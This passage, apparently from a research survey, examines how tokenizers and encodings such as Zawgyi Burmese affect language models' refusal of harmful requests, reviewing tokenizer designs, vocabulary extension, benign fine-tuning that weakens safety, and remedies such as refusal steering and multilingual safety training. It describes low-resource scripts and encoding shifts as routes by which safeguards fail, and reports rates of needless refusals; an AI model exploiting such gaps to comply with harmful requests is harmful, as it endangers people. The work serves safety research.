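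There seems to be no recent estimate of how much Burmese text is in Zawgyi. Facebook has since turned off automatic conversion between the encodings, according to a petition update by Saw Aung Myin (2025). This may mean few users still need the conversion, but turning it off does not convert old Zawgyi posts and web pages.

Such pages end up in training data. *Facebook AI's WAT19 Myanmar-English Translation Task Submission* (2019) reports both encodings in Burmese text from Common Crawl. *MADLAD-400* (2023), which presents a multilingual web dataset, reports that a large fraction of online text in the Burmese script was in Zawgyi. The dataset's creators converted every document that a detector rated more than 50% likely to be Zawgyi. *Myanmar XNLI* (2025) warns that some Zawgyi text remains online and may still enter raw datasets.

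Training on a mix of Unicode and Zawgyi divides an already small amount of Burmese text between two sets of token patterns. If developers convert all of it to Unicode, the model learns more from the same text but sees almost no Zawgyi in training, so Zawgyi prompts become less familiar to it. Converting the training data works best if developers also convert users' prompts.

### What researchers have tested

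The closest experiment measured accuracy instead of refusal. *TokSuite* (Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues, 2025) trained 14 models of about a billion parameters that differed only in their tokenizers, then tested them on 40 easy questions in English, Chinese, Farsi, Italian and Turkish, and on variants written by native speakers. In some Farsi variants the writers added or left out optional vowel marks, and in some Turkish ones they typed *s* for *ş*, as people do on English keyboards.

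Typing errors and similar noise hurt accuracy more in the other languages than in English. The model that read single bytes was among the most robust, even though it had trained on only about 100 gigabytes of text, compared with 471 for the model with Gemma 2's tokenizer. Heavy splitting may help because a small change in spelling leaves most of the tokens intact. For example, typing the Arabic *y* instead of the Persian one in ایران changes only two of the word's ten bytes. A tokenizer with one token for the usual spelling can't use that token for the altered word.

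These models had no refusal training, and most of the variants differ visibly from the original. *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages* doesn't answer the question either, because it compares different token splits of the same string, while two encodings of a word are different strings. Burmese benchmarks offer little help. The prompt templates in *BURMESE-SAN* (2026), for example, are in formal, standard Burmese.

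The safety studies described earlier used translated prompts, presumably in one encoding per language. Their refusal rates may not apply to people whose text is encoded differently.

### What a refusal test would measure

Native speakers could type the same harmful requests on the keyboards and phones they normally use, and researchers could record which encodings occur and how often. They would then give a model each request in two naturally occurring encodings and compare the answers. Suppose 200 requests produced these invented results:

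| | Refused in encoding B | Not refused in encoding B |
|---|---|---|
| Refused in encoding A | 150 | 20 |
| Not refused in encoding A | 5 | 25 |

The refusal rate is 85% in encoding A and 77.5% in encoding B. Of the 25 requests with different outcomes, 20 were refused only in encoding A and 5 only in encoding B. If encoding had no effect, a split at least this uneven would occur by chance only about 0.4% of the time. Because both versions are in the same language, translation and resource level could not explain the difference.

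A model that can't interpret Zawgyi text might refuse less often without giving any more harmful help. As in the Odia experiment proposed earlier, the test should therefore include harmless requests, and native speakers should separate harmful help from irrelevant replies.

How much the test can show about splitting would depend on the script. Breaking Korean syllables into letters makes the text both longer and less familiar to the model, so either change could cause a fall in refusals. The name of Myanmar has 13 code points and 39 bytes in both Unicode and Zawgyi. If a tokenizer used one token per byte, the two versions would be equally long, and any difference in refusals would have to come from the unfamiliar sequence. Repeating the test after normalizing or converting the text would show how much of the difference those steps remove.

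## Which tokenizer designs would treat scripts more evenly, and would that improve safety?

Developers can already build tokenizers that treat scripts far more evenly, and models trained with the best of them are nearly as accurate as models with ordinary tokenizers. Nobody seems to have measured whether these models are safer. Changing the tokenizer of a finished model requires further training, which can weaken refusals the model has learned.

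### Choosing merges for the worst-compressed language

Ordinary byte-pair encoding merges the most frequent pair of adjacent tokens in the whole corpus, so most merges go to languages with a lot of text. *Parity-Aware Byte-Pair Encoding* (Foroutan, Meister and colleagues, 2025) presents an algorithm that, before each merge, checks how many tokens each language needs for the same translated sentences. It then merges the most frequent pair in the language that needs the most tokens, and applies that merge to text in all languages.

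Suppose the training text contains "peace" ten times and the Amharic ሰላም twice. The Amharic word has the bytes E1 88 B0, E1 88 8B and E1 88 9D, so the pair E1 + 88 occurs three times in each copy. The table shows two merges under each rule. Ties go to the pair found first.

| | Ordinary | Parity-aware |
|---|---|---|
| Text counted in step 1 | Both languages | Amharic, which needs 9 tokens to English's 5 |
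| Merge 1 | p + e (10 times) | E1 + 88 (6 times) |
| Text counted in step 2 | Both languages | Amharic, which needs 6 tokens to English's 5 |
| Merge 2 | pe + a (10 times) | E1 88 + B0 (2 times) |
| "Peace" after two merges | pea / c / e | p / e / a / c / e |
| ሰላም after two merges | 9 single bytes | E1 88 B0 / E1 88 / 8B / E1 88 / 9D |
| Token premium | 9/3 = 3.0 | 5/5 = 1.0 |
| Tokens in the whole text | 48 | 60 |

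The parity-aware rule removes the premium, but the text as a whole takes 25% more tokens. The increase was much smaller in practice, at about 2% with 30 languages and a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens. The average number of tokens per word rose from 3.99 to 4.08, while the Gini coefficient for token counts fell from 0.064 to 0.007.

To test accuracy, Foroutan and colleagues trained models with 3 billion parameters and compared them on 12 benchmarks in 22 languages. They used hybrid tokenizers, which choose the first half of their merges by the ordinary rule and so treat languages slightly less equally. With the simpler hybrid, scores rose in 14 languages and fell in six, mostly by less than the standard error. However, the test is weak evidence about rare scripts. The model with the ordinary tokenizer did no better than random guessing in Bengali (25.0%) and Tamil (31.3%), so it had hardly any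 ability in those languages that a different tokenizer could damage.

The method needs some parallel text to compare languages fairly, although a small amount is enough. It also can't merge across the chunks that a pre-tokenizer creates, so if the pre-tokenizer cuts a language's words at every vowel sign, that language could remain the worst-compressed however many merges it received. One variant avoids getting stuck on such a language by limiting how many of the last 100 merges can go to the same one.

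### Why larger vocabularies made it less even

Lee and colleagues included the method in their Southeast Asian experiment. It was by far the most even design they compared, but it became less even as the vocabulary grew. Between 45,000 and 135,000 tokens, its Gini coefficient rose from 0.021 to 0.029 and its mean premium from 1.15 to 1.25. The ordinary tokenizer became more even over the same range but remained far less even than this method.

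The gap widened because larger vocabularies shortened English more than the other languages. The researchers measured a 36% increase in the gap on the text that had guided the merges. The rule helps whichever language is worst off but doesn't stop the best-off language from improving too. English can benefit even when the program never selects it, because a merge chosen for Malay or Tagalog also applies to English words with the same letters.

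The researchers also trained four models of 1.5 billion parameters on the same text, each with a different design. The table includes two designs described below, MYTE and the Byte Latent Transformer. Training time is in hours on eight H200 chips. HellaSwag tests English sentence completion (chance is 25%), and XNLI tests whether one sentence follows from another in several languages (chance is 33%). The last column is a translation score out of 100.

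| Design | Gini | Mean premium | Training hours | HellaSwag | XNLI | English to Asian languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary byte-pair encoding | 0.220 | 1.73 | 68 | 54.4 | 40.6 | 13.4 |
| Parity-aware encoding | 0.028 | 1.24 | 87 | 53.2 | 40.4 | 11.4 |
| MYTE | 0.086 | 1.23 | 300 | 44.5 | 42.5 | 14.8 |
| Byte Latent Transformer | 0.212 | 2.87 | 160 | 44.8 | 36.3 | 10.8 |

Parity-aware encoding made token counts more even across languages but did not make the model better at Asian languages. The model with the ordinary tokenizer scored at least slightly higher on all six classification tests and in both directions of translation. Parity-aware training also took 28% longer, because about 90% of the training sentences were English and English needed more tokens under the new encoding. The scores agree with Meister's finding that the most equal tokenizer does not necessarily produce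 the best model.

### Reading bytes or characters directly

A model can avoid the vocabulary problem by reading raw bytes, as Google's ByT5 does. It needs embeddings for only the 256 byte values and a few special markers, so every script is covered and no language takes up more of the vocabulary than another.

A byte-level model would still treat scripts unequally, because UTF-8 uses more bytes per character for some scripts than for others. Shan would have a premium of 3.94 over English, down from 15 with GPT-4's tokenizer. The premium falls because English gets longer. An English token holds about five bytes, so a byte-level model takes about five times as many steps to read English as a model with GPT-4's tokenizer. A Shan token holds only about 1.3 bytes, so Shan text also gets longer, by roughly a third, and its users would wait longer for each answer.

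Reading whole characters reduces the Shan premium to 1.42. CANINE, another Google model, reads characters by their Unicode code points. A table with a row for every possible code point would be very large, so CANINE computes each character's vector from a few small shared tables. It then shortens the sequence fourfold before its main layers. CANINE cannot write text, so it has no refusals to test.

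Neither approach adds any training text, so a byte model sees as little Khmer as any other model trained on the same data.

The Byte Latent Transformer, which Meta's researchers introduced in 2024, tries to avoid the cost of long byte sequences. It works in four steps:

1. A small model reads the text and estimates how hard each next byte is to predict.
2. The system starts a new group of bytes, called a patch, wherever the next byte is hard to predict.
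3. A light encoder turns each patch into one vector, and a large model processes these vectors.
4. A light decoder turns the results back into bytes.

Predictable text therefore gets long patches and needs little computation. Lee and colleagues report that, in the original experiments, this method cut the computation needed to run the model by up to half compared with using Llama 3's tokenizer, without lowering accuracy.

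But a model can predict text well only in languages it has seen enough of, so languages with little training data are still split into more patches. In the Southeast Asian test, languages in the Latin alphabet needed 2.36 times as many patches as English, and those in Burmese, Khmer, Lao, Tamil and Thai script needed 3.38 times as many. UTF-8 can't explain most of the Latin-alphabet figure, because Indonesian, Malay and Tagalog letters take one byte each, as English letters do. The more likely cause is that the small model had seen much more English. Larger patches raised the mean premium from 2.87 to 3.06.

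### Encodings that give scripts similar lengths

MYTE, from 2024, still uses bytes but replaces UTF-8. A program called Morfessor finds common word parts (morphemes), such as stems and endings, in each language, and MYTE gives each one its own short byte code. A Burmese morpheme of four characters takes 12 bytes in UTF-8 but may take only a few in MYTE. Translations of the same text differ less in their number of morphemes than in their number of letters, so encoding morphemes treats languages more evenly.

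In the original tests, MYTE shortened text in all 99 languages. The reduction ranged from 1% in Vietnamese and Chinese to nearly 70% in Burmese, and the highest premium fell from 3.5 to 1.7. A ByT5-style model using MYTE scored 75.3 on multilingual question answering, compared with 73.2 for ByT5.

As the table above shows, MYTE did best on XNLI and translation, so encoding whole morphemes may help with meaning. It did much worse in English, and on a story-completion test in several languages it scored 50.6%, where chance is 50%. MYTE also split the training text into 269 billion units, compared with 72 billion for the ordinary tokenizer, and training took more than four times as long.

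### Giving translations the same token

The designs described so far change how many tokens a word takes, but an Amharic word and its English translation still start training with unrelated embeddings. In *Parallel Tokenizers*, Al Kautsar and Koto (2025) gave translations, such as the English "eat" and the Hausa *ci*, the same position in the vocabulary and therefore the same embedding.

One tokenizer design starts with an English vocabulary of 30,522 tokens and keeps the two thirds that are ordinary words. Google Translate translates each word into 13 low-resource languages, and each translation takes the English word's position in its own language's vocabulary. Tokens from a tokenizer trained on that language fill the remaining positions. On average, 61% of all tokens line up across languages. A separate vector marks the language, so the model can distinguish tokens that share a position.

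Giving each language its own tokenizer, with vocabularies aligned by meaning, reduced the average number of tokens per word from 1.89 with one shared tokenizer to 1.57. The average fell from 2.43 to 1.82 in Amharic and from 2.61 to 1.83 in Tigrinya, which also uses the Ethiopic script. The reduction probably came from each language having a whole vocabulary to itself rather than from the alignment, since separate tokenizers without alignment averaged 1.52.

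The average score on four classification tasks rose from 62.2 to 63.2 out of 100. It is unclear how much of this gain came from the alignment, because the new model also had shorter sequences, the language vectors and a different learning rate. Another weakness of the design is that a word with two meanings gets only one translation, so the "kill" in "kill time" would share an embedding with a word for killing in every other language.

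### Adding tokens to an existing model

Training a new model is expensive, so developers often extend the vocabulary of an existing one. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (Raj, Pasunuti and colleagues, 2026) describes how the Indian company Gnani.AI did this with NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Nano. The company continued the tokenizer's merges on text in eight Indian languages and added 32,000 tokens to the original 131,072. The mean number of tokens per word fell from 3.55 to 2.18. Gujarati improved most, from 3.61 to 1.91, and Hindi least, from 2.05 to 1.66.

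The gain is limited to the scripts the developers chose. They did not target Odia or Punjabi, and Tamil typed in Latin letters still takes 5.96 tokens per word, compared with 2.31 in Tamil script.

The developers set each new token's initial embedding to the average of the embeddings of the old tokens that had spelled it. For example, old embeddings of (2, 0), (0, 4) and (1, 2) would give (1, 2). This is better than a random vector, but an average ignores order. If "over" and "take" were tokens, new tokens for "overtake" and "takeover" would start with the same embedding.

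The model then has to learn to use the new tokens without forgetting what it knew. The developers first trained only the new vectors and kept everything else fixed. They checked the model's English with HellaSwag and got it wrong twice before they succeeded:

| Stage | HellaSwag score |
|---|---|
| Original model | 79.0% |
| New tokens added, no training | 71.5% |
| First attempt, in which the old vectors also changed | 34.0% |
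| Second attempt, trained only on Indian languages | 50.0% |
| Final version, with 10% English text | 79.0% |

In the first attempt, the training program shrank every weight slightly at each step, including those that should have stayed fixed. This changed the old vectors by only about 4%, but that was enough to bring the model's performance close to chance. The second attempt failed because training only on Indian languages made the new tokens too likely to be predicted next, even in English, which made the old tokens less likely.

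The developers then trained the whole model on about 1.27 trillion more tokens, followed by instruction training and reinforcement learning. The released model scored 5.2 points higher than the original on Indian-language tests and 1.7 points lower on English ones. Those changes reflect all the training as well as the tokenizer. Still, at least a developer with a large computing budget can avoid the loss of knowledge that made Sarvam AI abandon its own extension.

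### Which designs have any safety results?

In these comparisons, parity-aware encoding, MYTE and the Byte Latent Transformer were tested for accuracy but not for refusal. Both research teams tested models straight after pretraining, before any refusal training. Foroutan and colleagues included a truthfulness benchmark but reported its result only as part of an average.

The one safety-related result for parallel vocabularies comes from Al Kautsar and Koto, who tested hate speech detection in African languages. The score barely changed, from 69.6 with the shared tokenizer to 69.8 with the parallel one. This is disappointing because the design offers the most direct way for safety training to transfer between languages. If the English "poison" and its Amharic translation have the same embedding, refusal examples in English also train the Amharic word's vector. But detecting hate speech is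 a different task from refusing, and their models could not write answers, so whether refusal training transfers this way remains untested.

Gnani.AI tested its finished model on IndicSafe, a set of 5,965 prompts in 12 Indian languages. The model handled 86.5% of the prompts correctly overall, 85.6% of those on harmful instructions and 70.3% of those on gender and caste discrimination. Scores for the finished model alone can't show how much the new tokens contributed. However, the tokens were in place before instruction training, which is favourable because any refusal examples in Indian languages would have used them.

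### Harmless training can weaken refusal

Many developers extend the vocabulary of a model that has already had its safety training. They then have to train it further, and further training can make a model less likely to refuse harmful requests, even if the new data is harmless and the tokenizer stays the same.

Hawkins, Rawal and colleagues (2026), in *The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual Fine-Tuning*, wrote 1,000 harmless examples in English with the help of a language model and translated them into eight languages. They fine-tuned six small models on one language at a time, then gave them 440 harmful requests in English and in the fine-tuning language, using translations that native speakers had corrected. The table shows compliance rates (%) for the smallest model in each of three families.

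| Model | English requests, before | After English training | After Hindi training | Hindi requests, before | After Hindi training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 30.2 | 65.5 | 76.8 | 16.6 | 42.0 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 34.5 | 38.4 | 50.5 | 23.0 | 13.7 |
| Qwen3 0.6B | 83.2 | 69.8 | 36.5 | 42.3 | 4.8 |

Training on the same harmless examples made Gemma far less safe in both English and Hindi, while Llama became less safe in English and safer in Hindi. Qwen's improvement is probably not real, because it also began to answer fewer harmless requests, which suggests that the training damaged it. Gemma 3 4B had the largest relative increase in compliance, complying with four times as many Portuguese requests after training on Portuguese.

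A developer who tested only in English or only for general ability could miss such changes. Scores on a knowledge test did not move consistently with compliance. The increases were not concentrated in languages with little text. In Gemma 3 1B and Llama 3.2 1B, compliance in the fine-tuning language tended to rise more when that language was high-resource.

These models are small, and the researchers deliberately used strong training settings. With gentler settings, Gemma's compliance in Hindi still rose from 16.6% to 43.3%. A smaller test on models with 8 to 14 billion parameters again gave mixed results. After training, Llama complied more often in English and Qwen complied less often.

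Vocabulary extension usually involves much more training than this, on plain text instead of questions and answers. Yamaguchi, Morishita and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Catastrophic Forgetting in Target Language Adaptation of LLMs via Source-Shielded Updates*, trained two sizes of OLMo 2 on 200 million tokens in each of five languages, including Amharic and Nepali, without extending the vocabulary. The average English safety score fell from 0.851 to 0.797 in the smaller model and from 0.821 to 0.737 in the larger one.

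The researchers prevented most of the loss by freezing half of the model's weights. To choose which half, they ran 500 English instruction examples through the model to find the weights that mattered most for those examples. The safety scores then fell only to 0.850 and 0.805, and the models learned the new languages about as well. The tests were only in English, so they do not show whether the models refused harmful requests in Amharic.

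### New tokens in a model that already refuses

Adding tokens to a finished model creates another risk, because the new tokens were never part of its safety training. The model previously assembled an Amharic word from fragments in its early layers, but after the change it receives a single vector for the word. That vector starts as the average of the fragments' vectors and changes as the model trains on plain text. This training doesn't require the new vector to produce the activations that lead to a refusal.

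The effect could also be positive. Most models were trained on few refusals in Amharic, so there may be little refusal behaviour to lose. A whole-word token could end up closer to its English translation than the fragments were, which would help refusal carry over from English.

The closest thing to a direct test is *Adapting Chat Language Models Using Only Target Unlabeled Language Data* (Yamaguchi, Morishita and colleagues, 2024), an earlier study by several of the same researchers. They typically added 10,000 tokens to chat-trained versions of Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B for each of seven languages with non-Latin scripts: Amharic, Bengali, Burmese, Gujarati, Sinhala, Tamil and Telugu. The extended models generated text two to six times as fast.

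The researchers compared three ways of making the change. The first extends the chat model and trains it on plain text. The second extends the version from before chat training, then adds the difference between the original chat model's weights and that version's original weights. The third, their own method ElChat, extends the chat model, blends its layers with the original ones, and restores the original vectors of the special tokens that mark conversation turns.

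They ran three translated safety tests before and after. Most scores improved, by up to 20 points. The exceptions were on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions. The score there fell by 14 points with plain extension and by 11 with the added weight difference. ElChat did not lower the average score on any of the three tests.

None of these tests measures refusal. TruthfulQA counts correct answers, and the other two measure how often a model assigns a higher probability to a harmless sentence than to a hateful one. A model could improve on all three because it understands Amharic better, and still answer every harmful request. Changing the tokenizer may also shift likelihood comparisons, as in the earlier sycophancy example.

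When the researchers left out the step that restores the conversation markers, Llama's score for following English instructions fell by 8 points and its score on school mathematics by 21. Zhao and colleagues found that a model's decision to refuse shows most clearly in its activations at these markers, which come just after the user's request. Training that alters the markers' vectors might therefore also disturb refusal in every language.

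Yamaguchi and colleagues have published their extended models, so others could measure refusal without training new models. Comparing these with a version that had the same further training but no new tokens would show whether the tokens or the training caused any change. Native speakers would again have to separate irrelevant answers from harmful ones, because a model that understands Amharic better could refuse or give useful help where it previously gave an irrelevant answer.

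## Can safety be improved without changing the tokenizer?

Further training, and even small adjustments to a model's activations, can restore many of the missing refusals in Amharic, Khmer and other rare scripts without changing the tokenizer. Because these changes act after the tokenizer has split the text, their success shows that heavy splitting does not make it impossible for a model to recognise a harmful request. Splitting could still make refusal harder to learn. If so, heavily split languages would need more training than lightly split languages with the same amount of text, or would recover fewer refusals.

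### Safety training in 44 languages

Neuwinger and colleagues ran the broadest experiment, using a training set they built alongside the MSafeTemp benchmark. It pairs about 208,000 harmful prompts with refusals and 201,000 harmless ones with helpful answers, in 44 languages including English. They added 1.85 million general instruction examples to preserve the models' other skills, then trained Apertus on the whole mix and Olmo and Llama on a sample of 400,000 examples. In a second stage, they applied direct preference optimization to each model's own answers, favouring refusals over harmful help and helpful answers over needless refusals.

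The table shows averages on the 60-language benchmark, whose requests come from a different source than the training prompts. All figures are percentages.

| Model | Compliance, before | After fine-tuning | After both stages | Harmless requests refused, before | After fine-tuning | After both stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus 8B | 10.3 | 3.0 | 1.4 | 10.3 | 13.4 | 6.3 |
| Olmo 3 7B | 21.5 | 4.3 | 2.9 | 2.7 | 28.4 | 19.8 |
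| Llama 3.1 8B | 15.9 | 1.7 | 2.0 | 4.5 | 14.1 | 5.3 |

Compliance fell sharply in all three models. Needless refusals rose a lot only in Olmo, but all three models lost general ability, especially in mathematics. Llama's score on a school mathematics test dropped from 84.0 to 68.5.

Sixteen of the 60 languages had no safety examples in the training set, and compliance fell almost as far in those. It went from 11.0% to 2.3% in Apertus, from 15.1% to 3.3% in Olmo and from 16.0% to 2.1% in Llama. The 16 include Armenian and Georgian, so the training set had no safety examples in either script. The next table gives compliance rates (%) before and after both stages.

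| Language | Script | Safety data in this language? | Apertus | Olmo | Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amharic | Ethiopic | Yes | 31.8 → 1.3 | 5.8 → 23.1 | 15.3 → 3.6 |
| Bengali | Bengali | Yes | 8.6 → 1.5 | 27.5 → 4.5 | 30.8 → 2.4 |
| Yoruba | Latin | Yes | 26.7 → 1.2 | 15.7 → 2.6 | 20.4 → 2.4 |
| Armenian | Armenian | No | 12.2 → 1.1 | 5.4 → 4.3 | 8.3 → 2.3 |
| Georgian | Georgian | No | 13.7 → 1.3 | 6.3 → 1.9 | 21.3 → 2.2 |
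| Hausa | Latin | No | 11.1 → 6.9 | 19.4 → 6.0 | 8.7 → 3.6 |
| Zulu | Latin | No | 12.4 → 9.7 | 16.7 → 3.2 | 26.9 → 6.4 |

After refusal training, Apertus and Llama complied with harmful requests less often in Armenian and Georgian than in Hausa and Zulu, which use the Latin alphabet. The training therefore carried over to unseen scripts at least as well as to some unseen languages in the Latin alphabet. Llama's vocabulary extends GPT-4's, which splits Armenian into many tokens, so splitting probably did not prevent the transfer.

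Irrelevant answers again count as safe, which could explain some of these gains. The gains are most convincing for Apertus, which can produce refusals in both languages: after training, it still refused 4.0% of harmless requests in Armenian and 5.3% in Georgian. Llama refused no harmless requests in either language.

In Amharic, however, Olmo's compliance with unsafe requests quadrupled to 23.1%, even though the safety data included Amharic. Olmo may previously have given irrelevant answers to Amharic requests and then learned to answer them without learning to refuse. The figure may also be unreliable, because the trained model's average includes at least one language with fewer than 30 scorable answers. If that language is Amharic, 23.1% could mean as few as three unsafe answers out of 13.

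Refusal training can carry over to other scripts even when it covers far fewer languages. Neuwinger and colleagues also tested a version of Llama 3.1 8B trained on the European refusal data from Krasnodębska and colleagues. On a separate test, this version's compliance averaged 0.0% across Bengali, Swahili and Javanese, compared with 4.3% for the original model.

### Resetting the threshold with 64 examples

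Aziz and colleagues improved refusal without changing the model's weights. They trained a small classifier on ten high-resource languages to detect harmful requests from the model's activations, then recalibrated it for each low-resource language with 32 harmful and 32 harmless examples. The system adds the harmfulness direction to the activations if the classifier labels a request harmful, and removes that direction otherwise.

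The earlier two-number example shows why this can work. The weakly represented harmful request scored 2.2 and the harmless one 0.8, but the model refused only requests that scored above 3. A classifier with a threshold of 1.5 would separate the two requests, and adding the direction would raise the harmful one's score above 3.

The table averages the refusal rates (%) of Qwen2.5 7B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B.

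| Language | Script | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swahili | Latin | 49.2 → 69.0 | 3.6 → 5.1 |
| Yoruba | Latin | 43.6 → 70.1 | 26.7 → 27.8 |
| Amharic | Ethiopic | 29.0 → 52.0 | 8.9 → 11.7 |
| Burmese | Burmese | 41.5 → 60.9 | 6.7 → 7.9 |
| Khmer | Khmer | 50.1 → 74.5 | 5.9 → 9.5 |
| Sinhala | Sinhala | 49.8 → 76.4 | 7.4 → 13.9 |

Across the six languages, refusals of harmful requests rose from 43.9% to 67.2%, closing about half the gap to the 87.9% in high-resource languages. The average gain was 23 percentage points in both the four rare-script languages and the two Latin-script languages. This equal gain is hard to explain if splitting is the main obstacle. However, Amharic began and ended with the lowest average refusal rate, and the models differed widely. After the reset, Gemma refused 91.6% of harmful Amharic requests, while Qwen and Llama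 each refused about 32%.

The target-language examples mattered most for Llama. With a classifier calibrated only on high-resource languages, Llama refused 24.3% of harmful requests, down from 32.5% with no intervention.

Refusals of harmless requests rose by only three points on average, but by 14 points for Qwen in Sinhala. The increase may be larger for harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, which Balani and Panda used, because this test used ordinary instructions. Scores on a multiple-choice knowledge test hardly changed, but this is weak evidence that the method is harmless. Qwen scored only 26% to 28% in the four languages tested, and guessing would score about 25%, so it had little ability to lose.

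### Strengthening the refusal signal for every request

Faruna used a simpler method, which needs no examples in the target language. It computes a refusal direction from English prompts and raises every request to at least a minimum score along it:

new activation = h + max(0, minimum − score) × v̂

Here h is the original activation and v̂ is the refusal direction scaled to a length of 1. In the two-number example with a minimum of 5, the formula adds 2.8 to the harmful request's score and 4.2 to the harmless one's. Both scores are then 5, and the model refuses both requests.

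Something close to this happened in Llama 3 8B, which refused many more harmful requests but also nearly all the harmless ones. Other models did better. The table shows the percentage of requests that Qwen2.5 7B refused at the strongest setting.

| Language | Harmful, before | Harmful, after | Harmless, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Igbo | 22 | 60 | 10 |
| Hausa | 4 | 55 | 50 |
| Igala | 2 | 51 | 6 |
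| Yoruba | 1 | 36 | 24 |
| Swahili | 2 | 13 | 12 |
| Arabic | 11 | 1 | 0 |

Many of these gains do not come from real refusals. When Faruna read a sample of answers, most of those counted as refusals from the 7- and 8-billion-parameter models only expressed uncertainty about the language. The near-perfect results for Llama 3.1 70B are more credible, since 92% of the refusals checked in Yoruba and 84% in Igala were genuine. But Faruna did not count how many harmless requests that model refused. All the languages except Arabic use the Latin alphabet, so the experiment did not test rare scripts.

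Ivanova added the English refusal direction to Qwen2.5 14B for three languages written in Cyrillic. Compliance fell from 0.24 to 0.01 in Belarusian, from 0.88 to 0.41 in Bashkir and from 0.92 to 0.43 in Tajik. Adding the direction restored refusal almost completely in Belarusian, whose refusal direction already resembled the English one, but only partly in Bashkir and Tajik.

### Training a model to treat translations alike

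In *Align Once, Benefit Multilingually*, Bu, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained the model to produce similar activations for translations of the same request, instead of adding a direction to the activations during use. Their method starts from preference training on English prompts, each with a safe and an unsafe answer. For the other nine languages it needs only translated prompts, and it adds a penalty when the activations for a prompt and its translations point in different directions.

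The penalty uses singular values, which measure how strongly a set of vectors lies along each of its main directions. Two vectors of length 1 with cosine similarity c have the singular values √(1 + c) and √(1 − c). In the simplest setting, the penalty is then:

penalty = −ln(e^σ₁ ÷ (e^σ₁ + e^σ₂))

| Similarity of the two translations | σ₁ | σ₂ | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (perpendicular) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.69 |
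| 0.6 | 1.26 | 0.63 | 0.43 |
| 1 (parallel) | 1.41 | 0 | 0.22 |

Minimizing the penalty pulls the translations towards a common direction, so refusals the model learns in English should apply to all of them.

The training set had only 2,835 examples. In Qwen2.5 7B, English preference training alone raised the share of answers judged safe from 6.1% to 7.2% in Swahili and from 53.3% to 70.6% in Bengali. Adding the penalty raised the shares to 92.8% and 95.0%. On a second test, average compliance in five languages outside the training set, including Thai and Korean, fell from 8.1% to 3.6% with preference training alone and to 0.5% with the penalty added.

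The very low starting point in Swahili probably exaggerates the danger. Bu and colleagues also trained Qwen with *MPO* (2025), an earlier method meant to make the preference for safe answers equally strong in every language. That model gave safe answers to only 4.4% of Swahili requests on the first test, but it gave harmful answers to just 0.3% on the second. The two tests used different prompts, but the first test's judge probably also gave low scores to irrelevant or incoherent answers.

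The penalty had almost no effect on general knowledge in English. In other languages, Qwen's average score fell from 55.2 to 52.7, while Gemma 2 9B's rose from 49.3 to 54.6. The main results do not include refusals of harmless requests, so it is unclear how much of the safety improvement comes from the models refusing more requests of all kinds.

In *LASA*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) found the middle layer where a model's activations group most by meaning and least by language, and trained a small classifier there to detect harm. They then trained the model to use the classifier's output when it answers. All the safety data was in English, Chinese and Korean.

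| Model and language | Original compliance | Best ordinary training, same data | LASA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, Swahili | 46% | 19% | 8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Bengali | 39% | 9% | 5% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, Swahili | 56% | 44% | 13% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, Bengali | 27% | 11% | 5% |

Llama's tokenizer splits Bengali heavily, yet Bengali ended up with lower compliance than Swahili under every method in the table. Yang and colleagues also compared Qwen2.5 models of different sizes, which share a tokenizer. The better a model did on a Swahili knowledge test, the better its classifier recognised harm in Swahili. A model that understands a language better can therefore detect harm in it better, even with the same tokenizer.

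### Translating the request into English first

A system could also translate each request into English, check the translation for harm, and let the model answer the original only if the translation passes. The check would run on ordinary English tokens, whatever the original script. There appear to be no direct tests of this on rare scripts, and Faruna lists translation among the comparisons still to be made.

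If a test prompt was translated from English, a perfect translation back would recover the original, and the model would refuse it at its English rate. The main uncertainty is therefore how often translation loses the harmful meaning. Suppose a translator preserves that meaning in 80% of harmful Amharic requests, and a safety check on the English translation catches 95% of those but only 10% of the rest. The check would then catch 0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 10% = 78% of harmful requests.

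Translation can remove the harmful intent from a request but leave it grammatical, so the error isn't obvious. The rating guidelines in *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (2026) give the example of a question about hot-wiring a car that becomes one about starting a car. Such errors are most likely in languages with little text. A translation model has its own tokenizer, which may split a rare script just as heavily. Burmese typed in Zawgyi would also need conversion before translation.

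Some languages lack convenient translation tools. Ivanova had to use a commercial service because a free translation library did not support Bashkir or Tajik. A chat model used as the translator may refuse to translate harmful text, so Neuwinger and colleagues replaced harmful phrases with placeholders before translating their prompts. In a safety check, a refusal could serve as a warning, but only if the translator does not also refuse harmless requests.

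Separate multilingual classifiers can check text without translating it first. *CREST* (2025) presents one for 100 languages, trained on text in only 13, and *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) presents one trained on data in 46 languages, including Amharic. Good results from these classifiers would not show whether splitting text into many tokens weakens the main model's own refusals.

### What recovery implies about splitting

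| Remedy | Languages and scripts tested | Gain | Side effects | Rare scripts? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multilingual safety training (Neuwinger and colleagues) | 60 languages, 16 of them without safety data | Compliance from 10–22% to 1–3% | Lower mathematics scores; many needless refusals in Olmo | Yes, including Ethiopic, Armenian and Georgian |
| Threshold reset (Aziz and colleagues) | Six low-resource languages in five scripts | Harmful requests refused from 43.9% to 67.2% | Harmless requests refused from 9.8% to 12.7% | Yes: Ethiopic, Burmese, Khmer and Sinhala |
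| Minimum refusal score (Faruna) | Five African languages in Latin script, and Arabic | Large for some languages, mostly not genuine in small models | Up to 100% of harmless requests refused; Arabic less safe | No |
| Adding the English refusal direction (Ivanova) | Three languages in Cyrillic | Compliance from 88% to 41% in Bashkir and 92% to 43% in Tajik | Not reported | No |
| Consistency training (Bu and colleagues) | Ten trained languages and five others | Safe answers from 59.6% to 95.9% in Qwen | Slightly lower multilingual scores in Qwen | No; Bengali comes closest |
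| Safety training at a shared layer (Yang and colleagues) | Ten languages, three with safety data | Swahili compliance from 56% to 13% in Qwen | Little change in general ability | No; Bengali comes closest |
| Translating first | No direct test | Unknown | Lost meaning; translator may refuse | No |

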